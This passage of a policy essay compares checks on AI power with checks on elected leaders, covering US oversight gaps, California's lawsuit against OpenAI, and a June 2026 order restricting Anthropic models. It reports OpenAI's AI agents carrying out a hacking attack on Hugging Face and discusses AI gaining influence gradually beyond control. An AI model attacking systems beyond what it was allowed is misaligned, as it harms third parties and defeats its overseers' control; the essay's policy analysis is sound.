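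The United States had nothing as broad. Review before release was voluntary, so regulators could not block a model by withholding a licence. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still asking for the government to be given the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so they may be in much the same position as Donald Tusk's coalition in Poland, able to pass bills but not to override a veto.

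That leaves courts with an important role. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, defined in state law as something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state accused the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That objection is fair if other companies' agents did similar things, but that would also be a reason to sue those companies.

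California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change how OpenAI tests agents would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on the claims, whereas Sri Lanka's Supreme Court suspended the dissolution of parliament the day after opponents filed their petitions.

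Owners can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it paused its own training, but they also have the most to lose. California tried to strengthen oversight inside the company when it approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but this did not prevent the Hugging Face hack. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the binding agreement included an internal committee to review each model's safety.

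All of these bodies also lack a rule that a gradual gain in influence would break. Many constitutions limit a president's terms, but no law sets a similar limit on how much a government may delegate to AI. Legislators could, for example, forbid a ministry to use an AI system that it couldn't do without for a week, and require a public test every year. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as a two-term limit is, but people would know when somebody had crossed it.

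### Why an AI might be easier to stop than a president

Benjamin Netanyahu and Poland's Law and Justice party could say that voters had chosen them, and many supporters defended them for that reason. An AI has no mandate, so officials can restrict it without winning an election first.

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to an AI model within days of its release, without needing a legislative vote or street protests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on 9 June. Late on the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5 (IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

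An AI would also have many critics and rivals. Companies that sell competing models gain customers when someone exposes a fault in a rival's model. Attorneys general from both US parties have pursued OpenAI, so criticism of AI hasn't yet become partisan the way criticism of Law and Justice did in Poland. If that lasts, an AI's opponents wouldn't have to persuade people to act against their own side, which is one of the main obstacles that opponents of elected leaders face.

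The June order is weaker evidence than it seems, however. It covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic itself shut out everyone else rather than separate its users by nationality, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. More importantly, the model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Even so, Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. A government would find the same order much harder to give once hospitals and tax offices couldn't work without the model.

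Competition is also a limited safeguard, because customers who leave one AI will probably give the same work to another, which may have similar faults if its developer trained it in a similar way. An AI can't hold office, but people who depend on it can. If they won elections, they would have the mandate that the AI lacks, and opponents would again face an elected government with its own supporters.
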